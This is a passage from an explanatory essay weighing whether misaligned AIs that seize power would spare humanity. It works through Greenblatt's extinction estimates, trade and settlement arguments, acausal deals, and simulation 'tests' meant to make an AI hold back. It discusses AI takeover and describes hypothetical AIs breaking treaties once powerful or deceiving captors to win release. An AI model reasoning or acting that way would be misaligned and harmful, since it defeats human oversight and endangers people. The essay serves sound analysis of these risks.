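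Concern offers much less protection against a fanatic who wants to punish. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus worries that some people's values would remain harmful even after very long reflection. Fanatics may believe that it is morally good to make wrongdoers suffer terribly, and may count everyone who rejects their beliefs as a wrongdoer. Such a person can be generous towards friends and conscientious, and will feel obliged to inflict the suffering because they are conscientious.

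A comment in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want territory and have no particular wish to make anyone suffer. A conqueror might accept a compromise and leave a tribe alone if the sacrifice were small enough. A fanatic who aimed to punish the tribe would not spare it in exchange for more land.

### Small wishes in both directions

If restraint takes so few resources that a slight wish to spare people can determine what happens to them, so can a slight wish to harm or change them. Christiano accepted this, and the commenter who brought up the peaches raised it as an objection to Greenblatt.

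Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of having a small wish to spare people and, independently, a 50% chance of having a small wish for something that would kill them. If it has both, each is equally likely to be the stronger. Overall, the wish to spare people prevails 37.5% of the time, the harmful wish prevails equally often, and the AI has neither wish the remaining 25% of the time. People also die when it has neither, because an indifferent AI destroys them as it expands. So if the two wishes are equally common, people have a worse than even chance of surviving. If the harmful wish has only a 10% chance of existing, the wish to spare people prevails 47.5% of the time, close to the 50% it would reach with no competing wish.

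The objection is therefore serious only if harmful wishes are about as common as kind ones. Greenblatt thinks they are much rarer. An AI might become fixated on humans because they were so prominent in its training, but he expects that on reflection it would prefer something less specific than a particular fate for the people now alive. He also sees little reason for anyone to want to kill a powerless group.

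If reflection weakens an AI's special interest in harming the people now alive, it might also weaken a special interest in sparing them, as Habryka feared. Greenblatt can reply that respect for whatever creatures already exist is a general principle that covers humans, but spite towards existing creatures would be just as general. The stronger reason to expect more kindness than spite is that companies reward AIs for being considerate and almost never intentionally reward them for cruelty. This reason is weaker if training teaches the AI only to appear considerate.

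### Greenblatt's estimate, step by step

In his 2025 notes, Greenblatt combines most of these failures into one calculation. He assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over, and every input is his own guess.

He begins with his 85% chance of at least a small motive to keep people alive and his 20% chance that it would not be enough. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

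which he rounds to 70%. There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would give up more than a thousandth of their resources for people, which would usually overcome those obstacles. He therefore lowers the 20% to 15%, and the result rises to 72%.

This leaves a 28% chance that people lack protection from industrial expansion. Greenblatt lowers this slightly because the AIs may not want to expand fast, and estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction. He expects expansion to kill about 30% of people on average. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this, other cases in which a large fraction die for about 7, and cases with fewer deaths for about 7.

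Next he adds the possibility that AIs actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. Finally, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Treating the three dangers as independent, the chance that humanity avoids extinction is

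0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.78.

Extinction then has a 22% chance, close to Greenblatt's figure of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he thinks about 35% of people die, so the expected share of people killed is

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51,

or about half.

We can see which guesses matter most by changing them one at a time. Greenblatt says that AIs with complete power and no motive to keep people alive would end up killing everyone. If so, the chance of extinction from industrial expansion is at least the chance that the motive is missing, and 15% is what he gives for both. Calling the chance of a motive *m*, the total chance of extinction is about

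1 − 0.91*m*.

| Input changed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| AIs that want people dead cause extinction: 8% instead of 4% | 26% |
| The takeover itself kills everyone: 10% instead of 5% | 27% |
| A small motive exists: 50% instead of 85% | 54% |
| A small motive exists: 12.5% instead of 85% | 89% |

Doubling either of the smaller dangers hardly changes the chance of extinction, but each ten-point drop in the chance of a motive to spare people raises the chance of extinction by about nine points. If the takeover itself killed half of humanity on average instead of a quarter, the expected share of people killed overall would rise from about half to about two-thirds.

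The last row of the table uses the midpoint of the 10 to 15% that a reader on Redwood Research's blog set as an upper limit. The reader attributed most of that, 5 to 10%, to dealings with aliens, and another 1% to bargains with humans elsewhere who had built safe AI. Another commenter thought the chance of AIs sparing people out of niceness should not exceed about 25%, and personally put it much lower. A third doubted that anyone knows enough to give a number.

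Greenblatt has changed his guesses more than once. In an earlier comment on Soares's essay, he gave a 50% chance that AIs would kill more than 99% of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill everyone. He later lowered the first figure to about 20%. After publishing his notes, he became less hopeful about industrial expansion and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If he meant extinction from expansion alone, adding the other two dangers would bring the total to about 32%.

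In the same discussion, he separated the AI's own concern, at 35%, from payment by others. (In another comment he put slight kindness at roughly 50%.) He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AIs cared about trade of that kind and nobody offered them more for a different outcome. If both conditions held and the two motives were independent, the chance of having at least one would be

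1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.84,

almost exactly the 85% he started with. Greenblatt says that the two are correlated, because evidence that humans wouldn't bother to rescue others would also be evidence that AIs wouldn't. Correlation would bring the combined chance below 84%, and so would any doubt about the two conditions. With the AI's own concern as the only motive, the chance of a motive falls to 35%, and the same formula gives a 68% chance of extinction.

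## Can self-interest supply the motive where concern is missing?

Greenblatt's hope that an AI would have some motive to keep people alive rests largely on the chance that somebody else would pay it to. In the condition for restraint, a payment has the same effect as concern. If holding back gives the agent an extra chance *q* of receiving a payment *P*, it holds back when

*k* + *qP* > *c* + *b*.

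For an indifferent agent *k* is zero, so everything depends on who would pay, how much, and whether the agent believes it.

### Hot dogs and horses

People who expect an AI to trade with humanity often appeal to comparative advantage, David Ricardo's finding that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky illustrates it with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours for either batch. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

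This works because Freedonia's lead is larger in buns. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania 1.5, so both gain by trading two buns for one hot dog.

However, the rule compares trade only with leaving each other alone, not with robbery. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, so if taking Sylvania's fields would save it five, Freedonia does better by taking them. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans who took land from Native Americans instead of trading with them: "Their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on."

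The rule also assumes that both workforces stay alive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work didn't always pay for their hay, so owners sent horses to glue factories. People need food and land too, and an AI might get more from that land by covering it with machines.

Yudkowsky adds that Arnault won't pay $77 for a biscuit, even if it is worth that much to him, because he can buy one for less elsewhere. To keep its sunlight through trade, humanity would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than anything the AI could make with the same light. He thinks it would be odd if we could.

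### What a settlement is worth

People might still bargain over peace. Wars destroy things and the stronger side sometimes loses, so an AI could prefer a settlement. But it has no selfish reason to concede more than it expects to lose by fighting. If it has a chance *ε* of losing everything in a war, and winning would still use up resources *D*, the most it will concede is about

*εR* + *D*.

In the galaxy example, a one in a billion chance of defeat is an expected loss of ten galaxies, so the AI would give up one to leave people in peace. At one in a hundred billion, the expected loss is only a tenth of a galaxy. The AI would then give up the galaxy only if war would also delay its expansion by more than about five months.

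An AI that has just begun to compete with humanity has a good reason to reach a settlement with people, but that reason weakens as the AI gains power. If it signs a treaty and then builds robots for ten years, it may lose almost nothing by breaking the treaty. People could try to prevent this with a device that wrecks the AI's factories if humanity dies, but the device would work only if the AI couldn't disable it first.

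Soares describes a similar difficulty with an AI that is still locked up and offers its captors half the universe for its release. If they can't tell an honest AI from a treacherous one, they will release both or neither. An AI that breaks its promise after release keeps the whole universe, so it has no reason to be honest. Captors who could read its mind well enough to check its honesty could probably build a safe AI instead, and wouldn't need the deal.

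Intelligence doesn't guarantee a settlement either. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a war always leaves both sides worse off than some settlement would have, yet each side may have chosen the best strategy given what it knew. For example, an AI might hold out for better terms because it expects people to give in, while people hold out because they think the AI is bluffing.

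### A buyer it has not met

If people can't trade for their own safety, someone who cares about them might do it for them. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt lists several parties that might make such a trade, and the simplest is an alien civilisation that the AI meets as it expands. Soares thinks an AI might scan human brains before killing everyone, in case it later met aliens who would buy the scans. Kind aliens might then revive the people and give them somewhere to live.

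This rescue would come after the AI had killed people. Aliens could also reward an AI for leaving people alone, but the AI would have to give up its galaxy at the start, before it knew whether such aliens existed.

### Trade without contact

Some of those who would reward the AI for restraint could be too far away for it ever to meet. A deal with them would be an acausal trade, in which parties who can't communicate or affect each other each act on a prediction of what the other would do. People usually explain this idea with a puzzle called Newcomb's problem.

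In one version of Newcomb's problem, you can see into two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind, and otherwise nothing. Standard theory tells you to take both boxes, because whatever the second box holds, you leave with $1,000 more than if you took it alone. Yet *On Functional Decision Theory* notes that nearly everyone who takes only one box ends up with $1 million, while most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the people who get rich are the rational ones. In their functional decision theory, you choose as if your choice also determined what an accurate predictor had predicted.

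Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and a distant civilisation with plenty of planets would like people everywhere to live. The civilisation studies what such an AI would do. If it predicts that the AI would spare one inhabited planet, it turns ten of its own planets into paperclips. The AI never sees those paperclips, but if it cares about paperclips wherever they are and reasons like the people who take one box, it spares the planet because more paperclips will exist that way. As in Victoria and Paul's moral trade, each side gives up what it values less, but here neither can ever check on the other.

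The deal fails if the civilisation would make the paperclips anyway. Soares stresses that an agent of this kind doesn't cooperate out of concern for others. It will take advantage of anyone whose behaviour doesn't depend on its own. People who build a dangerous AI by accident have given it everything without conditions, so under this theory it owes them nothing, and somebody else has to make the offer.

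### Could the survivors afford it?

One candidate is humanity itself, in worlds where things went better. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches, and people may have built a safe AI in some of them. Let *s* be the total weight of the branches that survive, divided by the weight of those that don't. If every branch has *R* resources and sparing people takes *c*, the survivors must spend at least a fraction

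*c* / (*sR*)

of what they have. In the galaxy example, they need to spend a billionth if one branch survives for every ten that fail, and a ten-millionth if one survives for every thousand. If the ratio is one to ten billion, they would have to spend everything.

Soares thinks *s* could be far smaller. Someone who gives humanity a 50% chance of survival may be unsure how hard the problem is, and it could be so hard that humanity fails in nearly every branch. If survival is as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, *s* is about 3 × 10⁻²³. The survivors could then offer only about a twentieth of a star for each lost world, even if they gave up all 20 billion of their galaxies, with a hundred billion stars in each.

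David Matolcsi disputes this in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), the most detailed defence of such deals. He and Greenblatt replied in the comments that small chance events decide who is born, who falls ill and who does useful research. If one researcher's work lowers the risk by even one part in ten billion, and a single chance event decided whether that researcher was born, then survival can't be as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row. Soares agreed that 75 lucky events would very likely be enough if they could start fifty years ago. But a branch that split off that early contains mostly different people, who have many other doomed populations to rescue and less reason to choose ours.

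The reward for sparing humans could also come from other civilisations. Greenblatt describes something like an insurance pool, in which civilisations that don't yet know whether they will control their AIs each commit to rescuing those that fail, if they themselves succeed. His naive guess is that evolved life ends up with about half of all resources, and he thinks a hundred-millionth of the total would be enough to keep people alive. Soares expects the pool to require large contributions, because civilisations that fail will tend to fail for the same reasons.

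The survivors also have to want to give up planets. Matolcsi admits that giving up ten planets to save one is a bad deal for a total utilitarian. He would do it anyway because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die, and he intends to keep that resolution if he lives to see a good future. Dai doubted that such a promise could bind anyone, comparing it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult might well honour a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money on toys. Dai answered that this sum seems trivial to us because each extra dollar matters less to the rich, but the same fraction may not seem trivial to people who can turn every extra galaxy into something they value.

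### Is anyone watching?

Matolcsi prefers to describe the payment as a test. A future civilisation that has survived runs many simulations of societies about to build powerful AI. If computer simulations aren't convincing enough, it could use real planets with a fake night sky. An AI that seizes power in a simulation passes if it prevents other dangerous AIs from appearing, leaves people alone, and rewrites its own code so that it can't harm them for at least a billion years. An AI that passes gets ten planets in the real universe, and one that fails gets at best a computer to run on.

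An AI that has really taken over Earth can't be sure that it isn't in one of these tests. If *q* is its chance of being in one, sparing people gains it ten planets with probability *q* and loses it one planet otherwise. It comes out ahead when

10*q* > 1 − *q*,

or when *q* is above 1 in 11. Ten planets wouldn't make up for a lost galaxy, so the makers would have to offer much more to an AI that minded the delay. Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than a hundred-millionth of the reachable resources, even with rival civilisations expanding nearby, and thinks people could easily raise a ten-millionth.

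Before it can tell whether the world is real, the AI must bind itself not to harm the people on Earth. If it later concludes that nobody was watching, it can conquer the rest of the universe, but it can no longer harm the people on Earth.

Soares had attacked weaker versions of the idea. In one, people ask an AI for half the universe and use that half to simulate and reward it. They can't return more than they received, so the AI does better by keeping everything. In another, they threaten to make simulated copies miserable, and he expects a sensible agent to ignore threats so that nobody gains by making them. In Matolcsi's version, people ask for one planet, reward the AI with resources from worlds where humanity succeeded, and punish nobody.

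Soares's remaining objection is that simulators might reward something else entirely, such as filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi answers that the descendants of humans have an unusually good reason to simulate this moment in Earth's history. One commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, people should be kind to crows in case the descendants of crows are testing them. Matolcsi thought such a simulation much less likely. Still, few people would treat crows better because of the possibility, and an AI might just as easily dismiss the possibility that it is being tested.

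Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that wins could also run simulations, and reward young AIs for ignoring humanity. He thinks a good reasoner should consider only the humans' chance of winning and the size of their offer, not the number of simulations. That would make this ordinary bargaining again, with the weaker side getting a share roughly equal to its chance of victory. Matolcsi agrees about ideal reasoners but would run the simulations anyway, because the first AI to take over may reason more like a person and be more impressed by a million simulations offering ten planets each than by one offering ten million.

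None of this would do much to prevent killing during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for every death, but accepts that an AI might still use terrible weapons if they improved its chance of winning control of the real universe.

### Other bidders

After a private discussion, Soares withdrew some of his objections and accepted that simulators could make an offer worth taking. He still thinks the AI would in effect be selling people to aliens, because it would do equally well if the simulators revealed themselves, bought the people for one star and added a second as a reward. Other buyers might bid too. Soares expects few of them to be humanity's friends, and some may want people altered to suit their own tastes.

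Suppose three civilisations make offers to the AI in the galaxy example. One wants people left free on Earth, one wants stored copies of human minds and doesn't care what happens to the originals, and one wants a thousand people for a zoo.

| What the AI does | Payment, in galaxies | Galaxies lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves everyone free on Earth | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Stores copies and lets everyone die | 2.5 | 0.01 | 2.49 |
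| Keeps a thousand people in a zoo | 2.1 | 0.02 | 2.08 |

The friends of human freedom make the highest offer and still come last, because what they want takes the most resources to provide. If the AI can accept only one offer, they need to bid more than 3.49 galaxies. But the AI might accept several, since it can sell a copy of someone without killing them. People on Earth could then live in peace while a buyer did as it liked with their copies.

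Even well-meaning people who reward an AI for treating humans well may accept less than human freedom. Matolcsi's own proposal offers an AI ten planets for leaving humans alone, but it also offers two if the AI kills everyone and then runs uploads of their minds well. An AI that found running uploads much easier than leaving humans alone would choose the two planets.

An AI that cares about people has a reason to spare them even if it is certain that it is alone in the universe. An AI that spares them only for a reward will stop when it no longer believes in the reward, unless it has committed itself to continuing. If nobody anywhere cares about people, nobody will offer the reward. Habryka therefore describes such trades as multiplying whatever success humanity has elsewhere, which does nothing for people if there is none. However, a reward can work even on an AI with no kindness at all.

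Self-interest and concern can also add up. If the AI in the table valued people's freedom for its own sake at half a galaxy, leaving them alone would be worth 2.5 galaxies to it and selling the copies 2.49, so it would accept the friends' original offer of three galaxies.

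## Would a long future run by slightly caring agents contain little suffering?

A civilisation could leave every inhabited planet in peace and still cause more suffering than Earth has ever held, if the programs that ran its economy could suffer. It could also prevent all suffering but waste nearly all its resources on things that do nobody any good. So over billions of years, the survival of the weak populations already in its way doesn't guarantee that no new minds suffer on its account, and neither outcome guarantees that the future goes well. The argument that slightly caring agents would spare others when doing so takes few resources is mainly about survival, but people who are hopeful about humanity's descendants often extend it to the other two outcomes.

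### Why a little concern might go a long way

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018), Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether it would be good or bad for humanity's descendants to settle space. They judge a future by its total well-being minus its suffering. They argue partly that better tools make altruism easier. If you find someone badly hurt, you can now call an ambulance instead of carrying them home and nursing them. They accept that tools also make harm easier, and that factory farming does enormous harm even though nobody invented it to hurt animals.

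Altruism that requires little sacrifice can reduce suffering only if some agents still have it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt that competition will eliminate it because, as Christiano argued, competition over very long periods favours patience, and altruists can be patient too. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, thinks this may be right, but points out that humane values have only mild control over the world today and would be surprised if they had much more in the far future.

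Brauner and Grosse-Holz then compare what future agents will want with what we would want after long reflection. The two could agree, be exact opposites, or be unrelated. For example, the values of an AI that wants only paperclips are unrelated to ours, so it has no objection to happy people, just as we have no objection to paperclips. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider it very unlikely that future agents will value exactly what we find bad, because there are so many things to want.

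This makes opposite values rare but gives no reason to expect agreement, since an exact match is as improbable as an exact opposite if values are drawn at random. Brauner and Grosse-Holz base their case for agreement on future agents having more intelligence, knowledge and time for moral thought than we do, and on the values humans start with. Most people would prefer others to be happy, all else equal, and laws forbid many kinds of harm. If 5% of a society wanted to hurt some powerless group and 95% objected, probably fewer than 5% would do it, because the majority would punish those who did.

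The philosopher William MacAskill made a related argument in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. He argued that people often do things because they think they are good, but hardly ever because they think they are bad, so a civilisation is much more likely to deliberately create the best future it can than the worst. One critic replied that this comparison leaves out all the outcomes in between. Natural selection, for example, has produced hundreds of millions of years of animal suffering without anyone intending it.

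Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider harm that nobody intends. Future agents might create minds as tools, such as insects that help make a planet habitable or digital minds that work for them, serve in experiments or entertain them. These minds could greatly outnumber their makers. If the makers were indifferent to them, the minds' welfare would depend on how such minds happen to feel by default.

For animals, the default balance of pleasure and pain may be bad. An animal loses far more offspring from a fatal injury than it can gain from any one meal, so evolution may have favoured making pain worse than pleasure is good. Animals also flee from pain quickly, so they have to learn from it in a short time, whereas boredom limits how long they enjoy any one thing. Designed minds need not inherit any of this, and nobody knows what their default would be. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that makers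 with even some moral concern would probably give their tools lives worth living, because they could avoid most of the suffering and keep most of the productivity.

They also expect deliberate good to outweigh accidental harm. A human body spends about a fifth of its energy on the brain, and only a small part of that on its most intense experiences, so a mind built purely for happiness might produce far more feeling from the same energy than a mind built for work. If so, a few galaxies full of happy minds could make up for many galaxies in which workers suffer a little. They conclude that settling space would be good in expectation on most moral views on which welfare matters, but not on those that give great priority to preventing suffering.

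### A small part of a vast future

Someone with a suffering-focused view will not accept that happy galaxies make up for miserable ones. One such critic wrote a long reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, and based its moral part on the Very Repugnant Conclusion. This problem compares a world of extremely happy people and no suffering with a world that contains an even larger number of people in torment, along with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. If we add up well-being, the second world is better as long as that vast population is large enough. The critic finds this unacceptable, and thinks the average future could resemble a milder version of the second world.

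On such a view, it is no comfort that the share of misery is tiny. A civilisation with ten billion galaxies that kept suffering out of all but a billionth of them would still have ten galaxies of suffering. If each held 10²⁴ minds, the number Haggstrom supposed for a thriving Milky Way, there would be more than a million billion sufferers for every person now alive. The small share makes restraint easy for the powerful, but it doesn't lessen the suffering in those ten galaxies.

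The critic makes a similar calculation for wild animals. If there is a one in a million chance that humanity's descendants will spread wildlife to a million planets like Earth, or run simulations of nature on that scale, the expected result is one more Earth's worth of wild animals. If most of those animals have bad lives, this possibility alone adds as much expected suffering as all of nature does today, for as long as the new ecosystems last.

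None of this requires anyone to be cruel. People might spread wildlife because they love forests, and many who care about animals, including many vegans, object to interfering with nature. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that conservationists can act against the interests of wild animals without wishing them harm. The critic also expects the civilisations that spread furthest to be those that value life and growth for their own sake, with suffering increasing as a by-product of there being more of everything.

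Moral progress might not prevent this. The critic points out that anyone who predicted in 1921 that growing compassion would outweigh any new harm would have been badly wrong, because industrial animal farming was still to come. Artificial minds may attract even less sympathy than animals, since they could lack faces, voices and bodies.

Another of the critic's arguments should worry people who don't give suffering special priority. Many believe that a good life needs several things, such as happiness, friendship, knowledge and freedom, but that intense pain is terrible by itself. If so, a civilisation has to get many things right to create something very good, but can easily create something very bad by accident. A future with a lot of shallow pleasure and some agony could then be worse than nothing.

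The two sides also disagree about numbers. In a rough estimate that they call wild guesses, Brauner and Grosse-Holz suppose that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruism as on its opposite. They give a 20% chance that the universe already contains beings we would come to care about, and assume that a quarter of altruistic spending would then go to relieving their suffering. Of all the resources spent on either altruism or its opposite, the share that relieves suffering is

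0.20 × 0.25 × 39/40 ≈ 4.9%,

against 1/40, or 2.5%, that creates it. The critic thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most. That lowers the first figure to 4.5% and raises the second to 10%, so the civilisation creates more suffering than it relieves. The two are equal at a ratio of 21 to 1.

The estimate counts only suffering caused on purpose. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that most resources may go to aims that are neither altruistic nor cruel. If a civilisation spent a hundred times as much on such aims as on altruism and cruelty together, and each unit caused only a thousandth as much suffering as deliberate cruelty, this by-product suffering would add another 10%. That would reverse the result even at 40 to 1. MacAskill's point that people seldom pursue harm for its own sake is a good reason to expect little deliberate torture, but it doesn't change this figure.

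The critic does not want humanity to die out and strongly opposes any attempt to make extinction more likely. But the critic recommends working to improve the future and prevent its worst forms of suffering, instead of putting all effort into ensuring that humanity survives.

### A sacrifice that recurs

Sparing humanity requires an agent to accept one delay near the start of its expansion, after which it needs to give us little further thought. But to avoid creating new victims, the agent has to take care every time it builds something useful that might suffer, so it needs more precautions as its industry grows.

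Imagine that a civilisation runs its economy on programs that have a 5% chance of being sentient, meaning that they can feel. If they are, they suffer. A change to their design would prevent this but use up 1% of all computing. Let *w* be the share of its resources that the civilisation would give up to prevent the suffering if it were certain that the programs could feel. It makes the change if

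0.05 × *w* ≥ 0.01,

that is, if *w* is at least 20%. In the galaxy example, sparing humanity required a weight of one in ten billion, so this precaution takes two billion times as much concern. Acquiring more galaxies doesn't help, because the precaution still uses 1% of the computing in each new one.

The civilisation could do better by finding out first. If a hundred-thousandth of its resources would pay for research that settled whether the programs were sentient, it would have to redesign them only in the 5% of cases where they were. The research is worthwhile if

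0.05 × (*w* − 0.01) ≥ 0.00001,

which requires a weight of just over 1%.

| What the civilisation considers | Share of resources it gives up | Least weight at which it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Sparing humanity | One part in ten billion | One in ten billion |
| Redesigning programs that have a 5% chance of being sentient | 1% | 20% |
| Researching first, then redesigning them if they are sentient | 0.001%, plus 1% if they are | 1.02% |
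| A redesign that takes a trillionth, with a 5% chance of sentience | One part in a trillion | One in 50 billion |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz's claim that a little concern goes a long way therefore holds for the last row but not the second. They recognise that it fails if happy tools need far more resources than unhappy ones to do the same work, for example because suffering makes a mind work better. But it can also fail when the difference is small. A redesign that made the tools happy and kept 99% of their productivity would fall outside that exception, yet a civilisation with a weight of one in a billion would refuse it.

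The civilisation might also need many such precautions. If fifty kinds of process were in doubt, and protecting each took 1% of the remaining computing power, the civilisation would lose about 40% of its computing power. Even an agent that cared a great deal might hesitate to give up that much.

The result would change if concern grew with the number of victims. Suppose the civilisation gives eight billion humans a combined weight of one in a billion, and values each digital mind as much as each human. Then 1.6 × 10¹⁸ digital minds would have a combined weight of 20%. That is about 160 million minds in each of ten billion galaxies, and a civilisation that filled its galaxies with computers could easily have far more. It would then redesign the programs even though it cared very little about each mind.

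So the size of the future can protect the weak, provided that the powerful care more in total when there are more of them. If a civilisation instead sets aside a fixed billionth of its resources for everyone else, each of them gets less as their numbers grow.

### Who can be harmed?

The 5% in the example is an assumption, and no accepted test could provide a measured figure. People disagree even about animals. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite an estimate by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, that cows have an 80% chance of being conscious. They also modeled a future in which humans settle space and take animals with them. The result was good when they weighted each creature by its number of neurons, and bad when they used the square root of that number.

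The choice matters because it changes how much small animals count. A human has about 86,000 times as many neurons as a honeybee. On the first weighting, a human counts for 86,000 bees, and on the second for only about 290. Happy humans dominate the model in one case and suffering wild animals in the other. Two civilisations could be equally kind, run the same calculation and reach opposite conclusions about whether to take insects to another planet. (The model's other assumptions are shaky too, and changing them could reverse either result.)

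A digital mind's behaviour might be even less informative. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) observes that oppressed people have often won better treatment by protesting and going on strike, which chickens cannot do. Designers could build digital minds that never complain and willingly serve. Such minds might be content, or they might suffer with no means of showing it, and a civilisation that waited for them to object would never find out.

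The civilisation would also have a motive not to investigate closely whether its programs are sentient. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the essay series that includes *Convergence and Compromise*, warns that future decision-makers could convince themselves of the convenient belief that digital beings are mere tools, perhaps with help from AI advisers trained to agree. In the example, a civilisation that put the chance of sentience at zero would give up nothing to protect its programs, whatever its weight *w*. It could also err in the other direction. If digital beings received full voting rights and multiplied quickly, they could soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if they felt nothing or had poor values.

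Brauner and Grosse-Holz doubt that much value comes from the possibility that a civilisation would discover its mistake and stop. They think agents good enough to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly humanely anyway, and that most of the expected harm comes from indifferent or malicious agents, who would not stop. A slightly caring civilisation falls between these two groups. It might regret what it had done, but by then its economy could depend on the programs that suffer, and its slight concern would have to outweigh everything it would lose by switching them off.

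### A future without the worst harms, or a good one?

Preventing suffering isn't enough to make a future good. *Better Futures*, which MacAskill wrote partly with Fin Moorhouse, calls a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best one humanity could realistically hope for. Humanity could survive and be free from suffering without meeting that standard.

| What happens | Existing people survive | Little suffering | The future goes well |
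|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity keeps Earth while suffering programs fill the other galaxies | Yes | No | No |
| Everyone dies painlessly and paperclips fill the galaxies | No | Yes | No |
| Blissful minds painlessly replace humanity | No | Yes | Yes to a total utilitarian, no to most people |
| Humanity keeps Earth and paperclips fill the rest | Yes | Yes | Only if a small future can be a very good one |
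| Humanity keeps the Milky Way and blissful minds fill the rest | Yes | Yes | Yes on many views |

The fourth case could be pleasant for everyone in it. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people on a restored Earth or beyond it, with hardly any suffering among animals or artificial minds. But if more happy lives make the world better, a flourishing galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than a flourishing solar system. Such a utopia might then have almost none of the value that was possible, though few people living there would notice anything missing.

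They model a future's value as many factors multiplied together, so one serious flaw can ruin it. With ten factors each at 80% of their best level, the future achieves about 11% of its potential. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* objects that the factors are never negative, so the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one where humanity spreads suffering wildlife or ignores the interests of digital beings. This is a serious omission if the model guides decisions, because giving such a civilisation more power would make things worse.

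Forethought considers an argument that slight concern for others could grow stronger as people become richer. The argument is that selfish wants tend to be satisfied sooner than altruistic ones, so someone with even a weak wish to do good might eventually spend nearly everything on it. But selfish wants can also be endless, as when someone wants thousands of happy copies of themselves or a collection of galaxies. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of what they could give without shrinking their wealth. That is much more than slight concern requires, but it is weak evidence that extreme wealth makes people altruistic.

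MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade. If most people care little about digital minds and could treat them better at a small sacrifice, a minority that cares a lot can pay the majority to do so. Trade could also produce the last future in the table, which resembles the preserve Bostrom suggested.

In the example of the programs, however, the minority would have to compensate everyone else for losing 1% of their computing. That would take about 1% of all resources, and a minority that owned only that much would have nothing left for any other purpose. If the redesign took only a trillionth of the computing, almost any group could make up the loss. Trade therefore extends the protection that slight concern provides, but it works best in the same cases, where preventing the harm takes very little.

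Moral trade is less suited to producing the best possible future. Two groups that both want as many galaxies as possible, for different purposes, have little to offer each other unless one use of a galaxy can serve both. A group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom might agree to create minds with both, but two groups that each want every galaxy devoted to worshipping their own god probably can't find a similar compromise. *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* adds that moral trade matters only if some people have the right values, others don't, and the people with the right values have significant power. Its author suspects this combination is rare.

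Threats could cancel these gains. Forethought concludes that if people carried out even a small share of their threats, the future would probably not be mostly great on views that give suffering much more weight than happiness. If a civilisation could prevent threats, compromise would probably satisfy most of the views Forethought considers, but not those on which each additional galaxy matters as much as the one before.

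MacAskill has become only somewhat more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* he thought that, if humanity survives, the future would on average achieve less than 1% of its potential value. The arguments about moral agreement and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after studying them more closely he settled on 5 to 10%. That average could come from futures that have almost no suffering but are far smaller or duller than they might have been, or from futures in which immense happiness only just outweighs immense misery.
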